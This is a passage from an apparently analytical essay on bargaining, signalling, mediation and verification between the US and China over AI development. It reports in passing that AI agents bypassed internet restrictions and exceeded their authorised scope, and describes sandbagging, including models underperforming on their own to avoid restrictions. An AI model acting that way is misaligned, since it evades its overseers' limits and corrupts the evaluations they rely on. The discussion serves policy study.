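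A country that secretly meant to race would have lost little by pausing for two weeks, which is about a fifteenth of the seven-month American lead that Finke assumes. If that lead accounts for the difference of 0.3 between racing a weak rival and racing an equal in the running example, and each week counts equally, two weeks are worth about 0.02. The actual loss would have been smaller, because the pause covered only one kind of training at one of several American companies. A bluffer who expected to gain even 0.1 by seeming restrained would therefore have paused too.

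OpenAI and Anthropic also had their own reasons to pause. A lab that can't control its agents has to fix the problem before it can sell or rely on them, even if it has no intention of slowing down. The pauses therefore don't show whether a company wants a slower race or is only fixing its agents.

OpenAI's next pause was broader. In September it said it would stop "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). If carried out, this would also interrupt much of the research that agents do inside the company, so a long pause would set a racer back considerably. But a bluffer could announce such a pause, keep training, and lose very little. Foreign governments would need a way to check whether the computers were idle.

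Later that month, OpenAI shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). A company that cancels a release loses sales but keeps the model. A racer who mainly wants AI to automate research could still use it internally, and so would lose less than a company that depends on selling it. A signal of restraint should instead make a racer lose more. Beijing also learned from the news that OpenAI had a newer model than the public one, which is evidence of capability.

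The lost weeks and sales are what *Demonstrating Restraint* calls sunk costs. Even if these losses had been much larger, an aggressive leader would have had more reason than a restrained one to accept them.

The pauses are better evidence that the technology is dangerous, because a company has commercial reasons not to admit that its models exceed their authority. If Chinese laboratories are building similar agents, Beijing could respond to the admission by raising its estimate of its own racing cost, even if it learned nothing about American intentions.

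A company's action can be evidence about its government's capabilities if it shows what the company can build, because a government can buy or take over what its companies build. The US Defense Department has made awards with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Rivals may also think these ties are closer than they are. According to research quoted in *Demonstrating Restraint*, Chinese military researchers consistently linked the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, to American state power. Beijing can reasonably treat an American company's model as something the United States could use.

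A company's restraint is much weaker evidence about its government. The US government did not choose the pauses and bore little of their cost. Bessent had ruled out an American pause, and the November chip restrictions hardly suggested restraint. The government could also press a company to resume, or give the work to a competitor. A pause would be a signal from the government only if the government had ordered it or had committed itself to a penalty for ending it early.

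### Whether anyone believes costly signals

The theory assumes that the other side notices a signal's cost and works out who would have accepted it. Quek tested this assumption with three experiments in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*. In two of them, volunteers played a game in which a sender threatened to fight over a prize. The computer gave each sender an equal chance of being resolved, meaning the threat was real, or unresolved. The receiver got 6 points for staying out, 2 for confronting a resolved sender, and 10 for confronting an unresolved one.

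Senders could make their threat costly by giving up 2 points. An unresolved sender ended with at most 1 point if it did this and at least 2 if it didn't, so a bluffer would never make a costly threat. A resolved sender ended with 8 if it made a costly threat and the receiver stayed out, but only 4 if it kept the points and had to fight. Receivers should therefore always have stayed out after a costly threat and always have confronted senders who gave up nothing.

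Senders behaved roughly as the theory predicts, and the resolved ones were more likely to pay. But receivers were about equally likely to give way whether or not the sender had paid, even though the signal met the separation condition perfectly. When the threat was free, 51 per cent of receivers gave way in the online version and 56 per cent in a laboratory at MIT, although the theory predicts that none would.

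One reason may be that the cost was low. Quek later asked 1,707 American adults about a country that threatens war over territory. Each person read that the country's signal carried one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. They then rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 to 6.

| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost (2) | High cost (10) |
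|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost did not significantly affect a threat's credibility unless the country could recover the cost by carrying out the threat. Quek links this to Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve, because a determined state would have paid more. High sunk costs and tied hands raised credibility. High instalment costs did not make a threat significantly more credible than a free one, perhaps because people discount costs that a state has yet to pay.

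The differences between the four kinds of cost are less reliable. The signals in the first column all cost nothing, yet their average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording of the scenario alone seems to have changed the ratings by more than a point, as much as most of the effects of cost. Reducible costs also started from the lowest rating, so their rating had the most room to rise.

Ordinary volunteers may be a poor guide to how governments react. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment with members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Sunk costs and tied hands both affected how resolved these politicians thought a state was, as they did for the public. The politicians differed a good deal in how credible they found the signals, depending on their general views of foreign policy and not on their military or political experience. A signal that convinces one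 American administration might therefore fail to convince the next.

These experiments mostly concern threats, and people seem to find conciliatory signals harder to believe. In *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment with a representative sample of the US public, people saw mobilising a small part of an army as a credible sign of aggression, but did not see withdrawing even a large part as conciliatory. If American officials react the same way, they will read a new Chinese data centre as proof of hostile intent, and a long Chinese pause will do little to change their minds.

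## Screening by menus of terms and by mediators

Unlike costly signaling, in which the informed state moves first, screening starts with the uninformed state. It offers its rival a choice of terms, called a menu, and learns from what the rival picks. Insurers screen drivers by offering a cheap policy with a large excess and an expensive one that covers everything, because careful drivers tend to pick the cheap one. In trigger talks, A would offer B two packages, one that a weak B prefers and one that a strong B prefers. The menu is incentive compatible if neither type gains by picking the package meant for the other.

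A can't build such a menu from trigger levels alone. If one trigger gives B 0.2 and another gives it 0.5, both types of B will pick the second. Each package needs another element that matters more to one type than to the other. The most obvious is the risk of a race, since racing is worth 0.4 to a strong B and only 0.1 to a weak one.

### A menu with a risk of collapse

Suppose B can either take a trigger worth 0.2 at once or claim to be strong and ask for one worth 0.5. If it claims to be strong, the talks collapse with probability r and both states race.

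A weak B that claims to be strong expects 0.5(1 − r) + 0.1r, or 0.5 − 0.4r. It stays honest if this is no more than 0.2, so r must be at least 0.75. A strong B that makes the same claim expects 0.5 − 0.1r, which is 0.425 when r = 0.75. This is more than the 0.4 it would get by racing or the 0.2 it would get from the other package, so it makes the claim.

If there is a 30 per cent chance that B is strong, these talks fail in 22.5 per cent of cases. Under A's hard offer of 0.1, which every strong B refuses, talks fail in 30 per cent of cases.

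A weak B would settle for 0.1, but A's menu must offer it 0.2 to stop it from claiming to be strong. Economists call the extra 0.1 an information rent, which is the amount a state gets above its no-deal value only because it could pass for another type. A can lower this rent by raising the risk of collapse. The table shows the smallest payment that stops a weak B from claiming to be strong at different levels of risk.

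| Risk of collapse after a claim of strength | Weak B gets at once | Information rent | Talks fail | A's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0% | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.4 | 0.3 | 7.5% | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.3 | 0.2 | 15% | 0.63 |
| 75% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 22.5% | 0.69 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 0 | 30% | 0.75 |

The last row is the hard offer, which gives A the most. The menu in the row above gives A 0.1 less whenever B is weak, which is 70 per cent of the time. In return, A occasionally gets a deal with a strong B and receives 0.5 instead of 0.4. If the menu offered 0.4 instead of 0.5 to a B that claims to be strong, the talks would fail in 20 per cent of cases and A would still average only 0.70.

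In this example, A cannot do better by mixing rent and risk than by making the better of its two plain offers, the hard one of 0.1 or the safe one of 0.4. A menu therefore makes more sense when an outside body drafts the terms, or when two states agree on a procedure before either knows how strong it will be.

The menu gives a strong B more than a weak one, and no procedure could do the reverse. Fey and Ramsay cite a 1990 result by Banks, which shows that when only one state has private information, that state gets more from a peaceful settlement the stronger it is, in every equilibrium of every bargaining game.

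The main weakness of the menu is that A has to let the talks collapse three times out of four after B claims to be strong. By then A knows that the claim is true, and it would rather settle, which gives it 0.5, than race, which gives it 0.4. A weak B that expects A to settle will also claim to be strong, so the menu no longer separates weak from strong. The risk of collapse therefore has to be outside A's control. A legislature that might refuse to ratify generous terms could create some of that risk, but probably not the right amount.

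A could use a delay instead of the gamble. Suppose a B that claims to be strong gets its trigger only after racing until three quarters of the race's value has passed. A weak B that made this claim would get 0.1 for the first three quarters and 0.5 for the rest, which again averages 0.2, so it has no reason to lie.

But waiting reduces the benefit of an agreement. If, as Gan assumes, most of the danger comes in the last months before AI surpasses human scientists, an agreement delayed into those months would avoid very little of it. The delay could also be long. In standard buyer-seller models, frequent offers lead to quick learning and a quick deal. But *Armed Conflict Bargaining* (Fearon and Jin, 2021) shows that wars can last a long time despite frequent offers if the private information is about military capability. Here too, a strong B and a weak B differ in capability.

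### Chips and inspections

Some terms could separate the types without any risk of collapse. Suppose access to American chips is worth 0.2 to a weak B and 0.05 to a strong B, and granting it lowers A's payoff by 0.1. A offers B either a late trigger worth 0.2 plus chip access, or an early trigger worth 0.4 without it. A weak B gets 0.4 either way, so it has no reason to pretend to be strong. A strong B would get only 0.25 from the late trigger and the chips, so it takes the early trigger.

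These talks never fail, and A averages 0.67 if there is a 30 per cent chance that B is strong. That is less than A expects from the hard offer but more than the 0.6 it would get by offering everyone 0.4. The weak B's rent is still 0.3, but A keeps more because it provides part of that rent in chips, and it loses less by giving them up than B gains.

However, the example relies on a guess that a weak B values the chips more than a strong B does. Chinese laboratories complain about a lack of computing power, which is consistent with being behind, but a state with excellent researchers and too few chips might already be level with its rival and gain even more from new ones. If a strong B also valued the chips at 0.2, both packages would be worth the same to it, and A would learn nothing reliable from its choice.

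Inspections could separate states with a hidden programme from those without one. Suppose A adds 0.1 to B's share if B opens all its large data centres to inspectors. Inspections lower B's payoff by 0.05 through lost secrecy if it has no hidden programme, but by 0.3 if it has a secret laboratory, because it would have to close the laboratory. B therefore accepts only if it has no hidden programme. This assumes that inspectors would find the laboratory and that a state without a hidden programme has few other secrets. In practice, a government that refuses may only be protecting its military.

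### Rewarding a prompt report

A menu sorts states when they sign, but each state will later learn privately when its own laboratories reach the trigger. If reporting this starts the state's duties, it would rather not report it.

*Screening for Breakthroughs* (Curello and Sinander, 2020) analyses the general problem. An agent privately learns that a new technology has arrived, at an unpredictable time. A principal wants to hear about it promptly and controls what the agent gets from then on. The agent has a reason to hide the news because the principal, if free to choose, would use the technology in a way that leaves the agent worse off. For example, a manager may conceal that a good subordinate is ready for promotion because headquarters would move her to another team.

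The principal has to make an immediate report at least as attractive as a late one. Curello and Sinander prove that the best schemes keep the agent exactly indifferent, at every moment, between reporting now, reporting later and never reporting. The reward for a report must therefore equal the present value of everything the agent would get by never reporting. The principal can reduce this reward by treating a silent agent more harshly, but this also hurts an agent that has nothing to report.

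Often the best way to balance these aims is to give a silent agent good terms until a deadline and poor ones afterwards. A single deadline is best if each equal cut in the agent's payoff below its normal level reduces the principal's payoff by the same amount. In other cases, the terms should get worse gradually. Curello and Sinander compare this to unemployment benefits, where the agent is a worker who may be hiding a job offer. Germany and France pay a generous benefit until a deadline and a low one after it, while Italy tapers the payments.

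A treaty might work as follows. A state that has not reported crossing the trigger gets terms worth 0.5 a year for three years and 0.2 a year after that. If it discounts the future at 20 per cent a year, it needs these permanent terms in return for a report:

| Time of the report | Terms after the report, per year |
|---|---|
| At the start | 0.34 |
| After one year | 0.30 |
| After two years | 0.25 |
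| After three years or later | 0.20 |

A state that crosses the trigger after one year could stay silent for another year and collect 0.5 instead of 0.30. But it would then get 0.25 permanently, and that loss exactly cancels the gain. The scheme also gives states no reason to hurry, since a state that has crossed the trigger is no better off than one that has not.

A state whose laboratories really haven't reached the trigger by the three-year deadline still gets the poor terms. Curello and Sinander find that the deadline should be later when the breakthrough is likely to come later. Expert forecasts for automated AI research differ by up to five years, so two governments could easily disagree about the date.

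Other assumptions fit AI less well. The model assumes that the principal notices whenever the agent uses the new technology. This is reasonable for a worker whose wages appear in tax records, but a laboratory could let AI lead most of its research for months without telling anyone. If secret use were worth an extra 0.1 a year, every reward in the table would have to rise by 0.1. The model also assumes that the agent can prove the breakthrough has happened.

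The principal must be able to commit to the schedule. Neither Washington nor Beijing would let the other be the principal, and each would also be an agent. They could write the schedule into the treaty and have a joint body apply it. Even then, the state that expects to cross the trigger second may object that the best rewards go to the state that crosses it first.

### When an answer today affects tomorrow's terms

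All of these schemes require a state to reveal information, and a state will hesitate if its rival can use it later. In *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, Fearon (2007) models a government that makes offers to a rebel group but can't commit to keeping its later offers as good once the group accepts one. Economists call this worsening of offers the ratchet effect, and it can leave the government unable to tell weak groups from strong ones.

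The effect can make the menu that relies on a risk of collapse fail. Suppose A reviews the agreement when a quarter of its value has passed, and cuts what B gets from 0.2 to 0.1 if B has revealed that it is weak. A weak B that reveals this gets an average of 0.125 over the whole period, which is less than the 0.2 it would expect from claiming to be strong. A would have to give it 0.5 until the review to keep it honest.

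But at 0.5, the package for weak states starts to attract strong ones. A strong B could collect 0.5 until the review and then leave to race for 0.4, averaging 0.425, which is exactly what it expects from admitting its strength. An earlier review would require a larger payment before it, so both types would pick the same package and A would learn nothing.

A treaty with fixed terms and few reviews would reduce this problem. But AI develops so fast that negotiators will want to review the measure and the level often, and each review gives them a chance to use what the last round revealed.

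Fearon observes that in nearly all wars, the two sides fight for long periods without making serious offers. Something similar could happen in a race if each government worries about what a proposal would reveal.

### How a mediator can help

A state may be more willing to admit weakness to a third party than to its rival. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) models a mediator who has no money, no private knowledge and no power to enforce anything. The mediator meets each side separately, asks how strong it is, and then either recommends a division or abandons the talks. Each side can reject the recommendation and fight.

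Their model has the same structure as the earlier example in which both states have secrets. In that example, a race is worth 0.4 to each state if they are equally strong. If one is strong and the other weak, the race is worth 0.7 to the strong state and 0.1 to the weak one. Suppose each state has a 60 per cent chance of being strong.

If the two states talk directly, a weak one is tempted to claim strength. In the best honest arrangement, two weak states split the advantage equally, and a strong state gets 0.7 of it when facing a weak one. To deter bluffing, talks between two states that both claim strength must fail five times out of six. The overall chance of agreement is 70 per cent.

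The mediator does better by blurring what a strong state learns:

- If both states report that they are weak, the mediator recommends an equal split.
- If one reports strength and the other weakness, the mediator recommends 0.7 for the strong state two thirds of the time and an equal split one third of the time.
- If both report strength, the mediator recommends an equal split four times out of nine and otherwise abandons the talks.

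A strong state that hears "equal split" doesn't know whether its rival is strong or weak. Given the odds above, the chance that the rival is weak is one in three. Racing would give the strong state 0.7 against a weak rival and 0.4 against a strong one, which averages 0.5 at those odds. The equal split also gives it 0.5, so it accepts. It would refuse if it knew that its rival was weak.

A weak state sometimes gets half of the advantage even against a strong rival, so it gains more from honesty than it does in direct talks. The mediator can therefore deter bluffing with fewer collapses, and the chance of agreement rises to 80 per cent. The table applies the formulas from Hörner and colleagues to other odds.

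| Chance that each state is strong | Agreement in direct talks | Agreement with a mediator |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 69% | 69% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 60% | 70% | 80% |
| 65% | 68% | 92% |

At these racing costs, a mediator helps only if the chance that a state is strong is between one half and two thirds. Below one half, a strong state that hears "equal split" would think its rival too likely to be weak and would refuse, so the mediator can't secure agreement by leaving it unsure of its rival's strength. From two thirds up, every state would accept an equal split without a mediator.

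A mediator also helps in some cases where the racing cost is very high, by keeping weak states uncertain about their rival's strength. At a racing cost of 0.2 and a 20 per cent chance that a state is strong, the chance of agreement is 96 per cent with a mediator and 92 per cent without. The danger here is that a strong state could pretend to be weak, learn that its rival really is weak, and then race. To prevent this, the mediator sometimes recommends an unequal split even for two weak states, so that neither can tell from the recommendation whether its rival is weak or strong.

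In the direct talks compared here, each side makes a single claim, at the same time as the other. Longer talks might work better, although mediation still outperformed the richer talks that Hörner and colleagues checked. They also note that earlier work found no benefit from mediation when the secret is a state's cost of fighting instead of its strength. A mediator would therefore help more with uncertainty about laboratories than with uncertainty about how much each government fears the race.

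An arbitrator with the power to impose terms does no better than a mediator. With a 60 per cent chance that a state is strong, the best arbitrator would always give a strong state about 0.63 against a weak one. The strong state would refuse this if it could, because racing a weak rival is worth 0.7.

The mediator avoids the refusal by recommending 0.7 two thirds of the time and 0.5 one third of the time. These recommendations also average 0.63, and the strong state accepts each one. Hörner and colleagues prove that the best mediator and the best arbitrator always achieve the same chance of peace. This is encouraging for AI, because nobody could impose a trigger on the United States or China. But the result covers only whether states accept an agreement, not whether they keep it.

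The mediator does need to be able to end the talks without a deal. When both states report that they are strong, the mediator must abandon the talks more than half the time, even though an equal split would suit both. If the mediator always sought a deal, weak states would have no reason to report honestly. Hörner and colleagues conclude that a mediator who cannot commit to quitting is no more effective than direct talks.

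### A laboratory test

Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested this theory at Columbia University in 12 sessions of 12 people each, mostly students. Pairs had to divide 100 points. If they failed to agree, the total fell to 70. Two players of equal strength then got 35 each, while a strong player facing a weak one got all 70. In half of the sessions, each player had an even chance of being strong, and in the other half the chance was one in three.

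Everyone played 20 rounds of direct talks and 20 rounds with a computer as the mediator. The computer followed the best programme from the theory, which stayed on a screen that everyone could see. In another 30 rounds, a third participant mediated and could recommend anything. Before bargaining, players could claim to be strong, admit to being weak, or say nothing.

| | Even chance of being strong | One in three chance |
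|---|---|---|
| Weak players who admitted it, direct talks | 31% | 30% |
| Weak players who admitted it, human mediator | 38% | 49% |
| Weak players who admitted it, computer | 57% | 64% |
| Agreement, direct talks | 57% | 49% |
| Agreement, human mediator | 50% | 40% |
| Agreement, computer | 55% | 46% |
| Agreement predicted with the computer | 87.5% | 78% |

The theory correctly predicted that weak players would be more honest with the computer. They were about twice as likely to admit weakness to it as to their opponent. But the computer did not increase the rate of agreement, and human mediators lowered it.

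With even odds, the main problem was that strong players often refused an equal split. Those who had reported their strength honestly turned down more than a third of such recommendations. Refusing is reasonable if they suspect that some weak players lie. If everyone is honest, a strong player who is offered 50 expects exactly 50 from a fight. If even a tenth of weak players lie and everyone accepts the computer's recommendations, the opponent is slightly more likely to be weak, and a fight is worth about 50.3. Casella and colleagues prove that any amount of lying makes refusal the better choice. The mediator's advantage comes from leaving players unsure of their opponent's strength, and this stops working as soon as players suspect one another of lying.

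Players accepted the equal split more often than this reasoning implies. Strong players took it almost 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because they lost little by making a mistake. Risk aversion doesn't seem to be the reason, since the players who accepted most often were no more cautious than others in the rest of the experiment.

A mediator could drop the blurring and use a simpler programme, in which a strong player always gets 70 from a weak one. With even odds, this would lower the predicted rate of agreement from 87.5 to 80 per cent, but a little lying would no longer make strong players refuse, so the change might be worthwhile. However, the programme for the sessions with one-in-three odds had no blurring, and agreement there was also far below the prediction. Some weak players still lied, and so did many strong ones, who lost nothing by lying because they could take 70 from a weak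 opponent by fighting.

In real talks, the scheme would work only if each government believed the other was telling the truth, and Washington and Beijing trust each other hardly more than students playing for about $28 do. There is little other evidence. Casella and colleagues knew of one similar experiment, in which only one player had a secret and mediation raised payoffs moderately. Brunetti, Ferreira and Tarroux, in *When Does Mediation Work*, still describe the causal evidence on when and why mediation succeeds as limited.

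### Who could mediate over AI

Mediation between hostile states is common. Hörner and colleagues cite figures showing that mediators took part in 30 per cent of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and in 46 per cent of those after 1990. Single states made up less than a third of these mediators. Meeting each side separately and in confidence is also an established practice, which Henry Kissinger made famous in the Middle East in the 1970s.

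For AI, the mediator could be a neutral state, a senior UN official or a small group of scientists whom both governments trust. Any of them could carry messages between the governments, but the mediator's role in the theory is harder to fill because it requires secrecy and a willingness to let the talks fail.

Secrecy would be difficult to guarantee. Each government would have to tell the mediator how automated its research is, and the other's intelligence services would try hard to find out what it said. If a strong state learns what its rival reported, the mediator can no longer keep it uncertain about that rival. A public process would have the same effect. The World Trade Organization, for example, requires full transparency in communications between the parties to a dispute, which would rule out this kind of mediation.

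Walking away may be even harder. A neutral country would suffer from a catastrophic race too, so it would be tempted to keep looking for a deal after both sides had claimed to be strong. Both governments would know this and could bluff more safely. Professional mediators have a reputation to protect, so they are more likely to carry out a threat to quit, and Casella and colleagues think such commitments are realistic for them. In their experiment, untrained human mediators with even odds walked out after two claims of strength only 36 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent that the computer's programme called for, even though quitting earned them more than a rejected recommendation.

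A computer program might therefore be a better mediator than a diplomat. Both governments could inspect the code, enter their reports in private, and receive either a recommended trigger or a notice that the talks were over. The program would end the talks whenever its code required it to, but nothing would stop the governments from meeting again the following week. A weak state that expected this would have much less to fear from bluffing.

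## Proving capability, and why its absence is harder to prove

A mediator depends on what each government tells it, and with a menu or a costly signal, A has to infer B's type from B's choice. If B could prove how strong it is, A wouldn't have to rely on B's word or infer its type. In the simplest theory of such proof, every state ends up revealing its type, including states that would rather not.

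### How silence gives a state away

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981, as DiGiovanni and Clifton recount in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023). Suppose B is weak, middling or strong, and would win 0.2, 0.35 or 0.5 respectively in a race. A thinks the three types are equally likely. Racing reduces each state's payoff by 0.2, and the two settle in the middle of the bargaining range, so B gets the share that A expects it to win in a race. B can withhold evidence but can't fake it.

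If every type stays silent, A gives B the average, 0.35. A strong B can get 0.5 by proving its strength, so it does. A silent B must then be middling or weak, and A lowers its offer to 0.275, the average of those two. A middling B can now do better by proving that it is middling, which gets it 0.35. Only the weak type still has a reason to stay silent, so A offers 0.2 to any B that shows nothing.

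Economists call this unravelling. It works with any number of types, because the strongest state in a silent group would always gain by coming forward. The weak state loses from this and cannot stop it.

Unravelling would solve most of the problems in the earlier examples. A would no longer need a single trigger that suited both types of B, because it would know which type it faced.

### What breaks the chain

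B may have no proof to give, a case the accounting scholar Ronald Dye studied in 1985. Suppose half the states at each level of strength have evidence of their type, and A can't tell which ones do. Strong and middling states with evidence still disclose it. But a silent B could now be a strong state without evidence, so A offers it 0.31, the average over all states that might be silent. A weak B with evidence hides it and gains 0.11.

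A strong B without evidence also gets 0.31, which it accepts because racing is worth only 0.3 to it. If nine states in ten had evidence, A would be more suspicious of silence and would offer a silent B at most 0.24. The few strong states that couldn't prove their strength would then prefer to race. An increase in the share of states with evidence can therefore leave those without it worse off.

A government could easily be unable to prove its AI capability. The country's best laboratory may be a private company that refuses to cooperate, or there may be no test that both sides trust. A rival can't easily tell whether the government is unable to prove its capability or unwilling to.

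Proof can also be expensive. A demonstration might show a rival which research methods work, and so help it catch up. If proving its type costs B 0.1 in the three-type example, a strong B still comes forward, because it gets 0.4 instead of 0.35. A middling B would get 0.25 by proving its type and 0.275 by staying silent, so the chain stops there and A can't tell middling from weak. (It can still run to the end if A expects middling states to come forward and treats every silent state as weak.)

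DiGiovanni and Clifton, of the Center on Long-Term Risk, adapt an example from Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar in which proving military strength would also expose a weakness. One country doesn't know whether its rival's army is weak or strong. The rival also has a weak point in one of two places, and the first country would gain from a surprise attack on the right one. It would lose more by attacking the wrong one, so it doesn't attack if both are equally likely. Inspectors assessing the rival's army would also discover where the weak point is.

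In the running example, convincing A of its strength is worth 0.1 to a strong B. If inspectors would also learn how to disable B's data centres, and B would lose 0.15 as a result, B keeps them out. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that if the first country thinks its opponent is sufficiently unlikely to be strong, a strong opponent ends up at war even though it could have proved its strength.

The chain also depends on a reward for coming forward. If A makes a final offer, a strong B gains nothing by coming forward, and it also has no reason to send a costly signal.

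### Why a low level is hard to prove

All this assumes that a weak state can prove it is weak. That assumption matters little when states want to look strong, but under a trigger, a state may want to seem less advanced than it is to postpone its duties.

Suppose B's laboratories have automated 20, 40 or 60 per cent of their research, and A thinks each level equally likely. A laboratory at 60 per cent can show inspectors everything that a laboratory at 20 per cent could, but a laboratory at 20 per cent can't demonstrate what one at 60 per cent could. It also can't prove that it has no better system running somewhere else. B can therefore prove that it has reached a given level, but not that it has gone no further.

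This is enough if B wants to look advanced. A state at 60 per cent proves it has reached 60, a state at 40 proves it has reached 40, and A correctly concludes that a state that can prove neither is at 20. If B wants to look backward, every type shows only what a laboratory at 20 per cent could show, and A learns nothing. If the trigger is at 50 per cent, A must then assign a one-in-three chance that B has crossed it, even when B is honest about being at 20.

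Inspectors can prove that B has a secret laboratory by finding it, but searches that find nothing establish its absence only slowly. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that B has a laboratory at one of 50 sites. If inspectors visit ten sites and find nothing, the chance falls only to 26 per cent. They have to visit 45 sites without finding it to bring the chance down to 4 per cent, and this assumes that they know about all 50.

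A reputation for hiding things makes the search even less informative. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but American intelligence concluded in 2002 that they were continuing. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, report that this conclusion rested almost entirely on presumption. Analysts knew Iraq was good at concealment, so the lack of direct evidence did not surprise them.

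Tests are therefore much better at exposing overstated capability than understated capability. This is a problem for a trigger that binds whichever state crosses it, because a state that wants to hide that it has crossed only has to keep its best systems away from inspectors.

Negotiators could reward prompt reports, since a state that has crossed the trigger can usually prove it. But a state that hasn't crossed it can't prove that, so its terms worsen just as they do for a state hiding that it has crossed.

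If either state's crossing binds both, some of the incentives reverse. A follower that wants to freeze the race early might claim to have crossed, and inspectors could ask it for a demonstration. But a leader that wants more time would still hide its progress, and the follower can't demonstrate what the leader has in its laboratories.

A better option may be a measure with a known total. If A knows from sales records that B owns 100,000 advanced chips, B can show that it has no secret data centre by showing inspectors where all 100,000 are. This fails if B can smuggle chips or make its own without A knowing, and no similar total exists for the share of research that AI leads.

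### What inspectors can establish about AI

Most problems in verifying AI agreements are still unsolved. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists about 400 research questions, including how to measure the American lead in AI and how governments could check that computers they already know about aren't being used to break an international halt. The institute favours such a halt, so it would have good reason to say these problems were solved if they were.

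Barnett and Scher think that governments can probably see much of each other's AI projects now, because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips. They warn that this could change in ways that are hard to predict. If developers could reach the same capability with far fewer chips, a rival would learn much less from satellite images and sales records.

| What a state might claim | What inspectors could check | What would remain in doubt |
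|---|---|---|
| "Our model is at least this capable" | The model's results on new tasks that they choose | Whether the state has a better one |
| "This data centre is idle" | Power use, network traffic and the chips themselves | What happens at other sites |
| "We have made no training run above the limit" | Records for all known chips | Unknown chips and falsified records |
| "AI leads less than half of our research" | Work logs and interviews with staff | What counts as leading, and any work left out of the logs |

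Only the claim in the first row asserts capability, and it is the easiest to check. A trigger based on automated research would need the claim in the last row.

Even a willing laboratory may not be able to measure its models' capabilities precisely, as METR's widely differing estimates of one model's time horizon show. A model can also score below its ability on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer can arrange this by training the model to hide an ability, or by testing it with poor tools and too little computing time. In some experiments, models have held back on their own when a high score would have led to restrictions on them. A government whose models held back in this way could report in good faith, but wrongly, that its laboratories were below the trigger.

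Sandbagging doesn't help a state that wants to look strong, but a low score proves very little when a state wants to look weak. Inspectors can often bring out a hidden ability by training the model further, but they need its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Laboratories guard these closely because anyone who copies them has the model.

### A threshold that two states measured differently

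The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1974, banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. Each side estimated the size of the other's tests from seismic waves recorded far away, and these measurements were disputed. Both governments expected some errors and agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

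The main difficulty was converting the strength of a seismic wave into the size of an explosion. American analysts had learned to do this with tests in Nevada, where the rock deep underground absorbs more of the energy than the rock beneath the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. A formula that was right for Nevada could make a Soviet explosion look two or three times too large. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, while many seismologists thought the tests were within the limit.

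In 1988, the two countries ran a joint verification experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in September. Besides seismometers, they used a cable buried close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the scientists calculated the explosion's power from how fast the cable shortened. A new protocol in 1990 allowed such measurements for larger tests, and the treaty came into force that December, 16 years after it was signed.

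Two governments with a trigger could try something similar. Each could let the other's experts measure automation in one of its laboratories, using methods agreed beforehand, and compare the results with the laboratory's own records. This would help with honest disagreements like the one over Nevada's geology, but less with concealment. A laboratory can hand its research over to AI without anyone outside noticing. The Soviet Union, by contrast, could dispute the size of a large nuclear test but could hardly deny that it had taken place, because the explosion shook the ground on other continents.

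The experiment was possible partly because relations had improved. Each side had to let its rival's scientists place equipment within metres of a nuclear device, an intrusion that governments rarely agree to.

### When inspection reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman argue that this reluctance is the main reason arms control is so rare, rather than the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating. A state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked, but it refuses because they would also learn things that would help its rival in a war or an arms race.

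In their model, B can secretly invest in weapons, and A can respond with an attack or its own arms build-up. B chooses whether to allow monitoring, which makes A more likely to detect an investment but may also improve A's prospects in a conflict. A deal therefore requires monitoring that is good enough to deter B from cheating but does not reveal so much that A would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

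These conditions can conflict. For example, suppose a secret programme reduces B's payoff by 0.02 in each period and has a 10 per cent chance of success. B's payoff is 1 higher if the programme succeeds than if B is caught and punished. The deal gives B a reward of 0.2, which it loses if A detects the programme or if the programme succeeds and becomes public. Before counting the lost reward, B gains 0.1 × 1 − 0.02 = 0.08 on average by cheating. If A detects an unfinished programme with probability τ, B loses (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 0.2 of the reward on average. B therefore stays honest if τ is at least one third.

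Suppose the deal is worth 0.12 more to A than conflict, and every 10 percentage points of detection give A information worth 0.03 in a conflict. A keeps the deal only if τ is at most 40 per cent. Any level of monitoring between 33 and 40 per cent would work. If success were worth 2 to B instead of 1, τ would have to be at least 89 per cent, and no level of monitoring would satisfy both states.

If monitoring revealed nothing useful for a conflict, a deal would always be possible in this model, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, A would see B's cheating at once and be no worse off than without a deal.

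The severity of the conflict depends on what inspectors have to look at. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Production is slow, hard to disguise, and done in a few large plants. Weapons work is quick and small in scale, and it could happen at many military bases, so inspectors would have to see many more secrets to find it. Coe and Vaynman also expect warships to be easier to limit without inspections than cyber weapons of similar importance.

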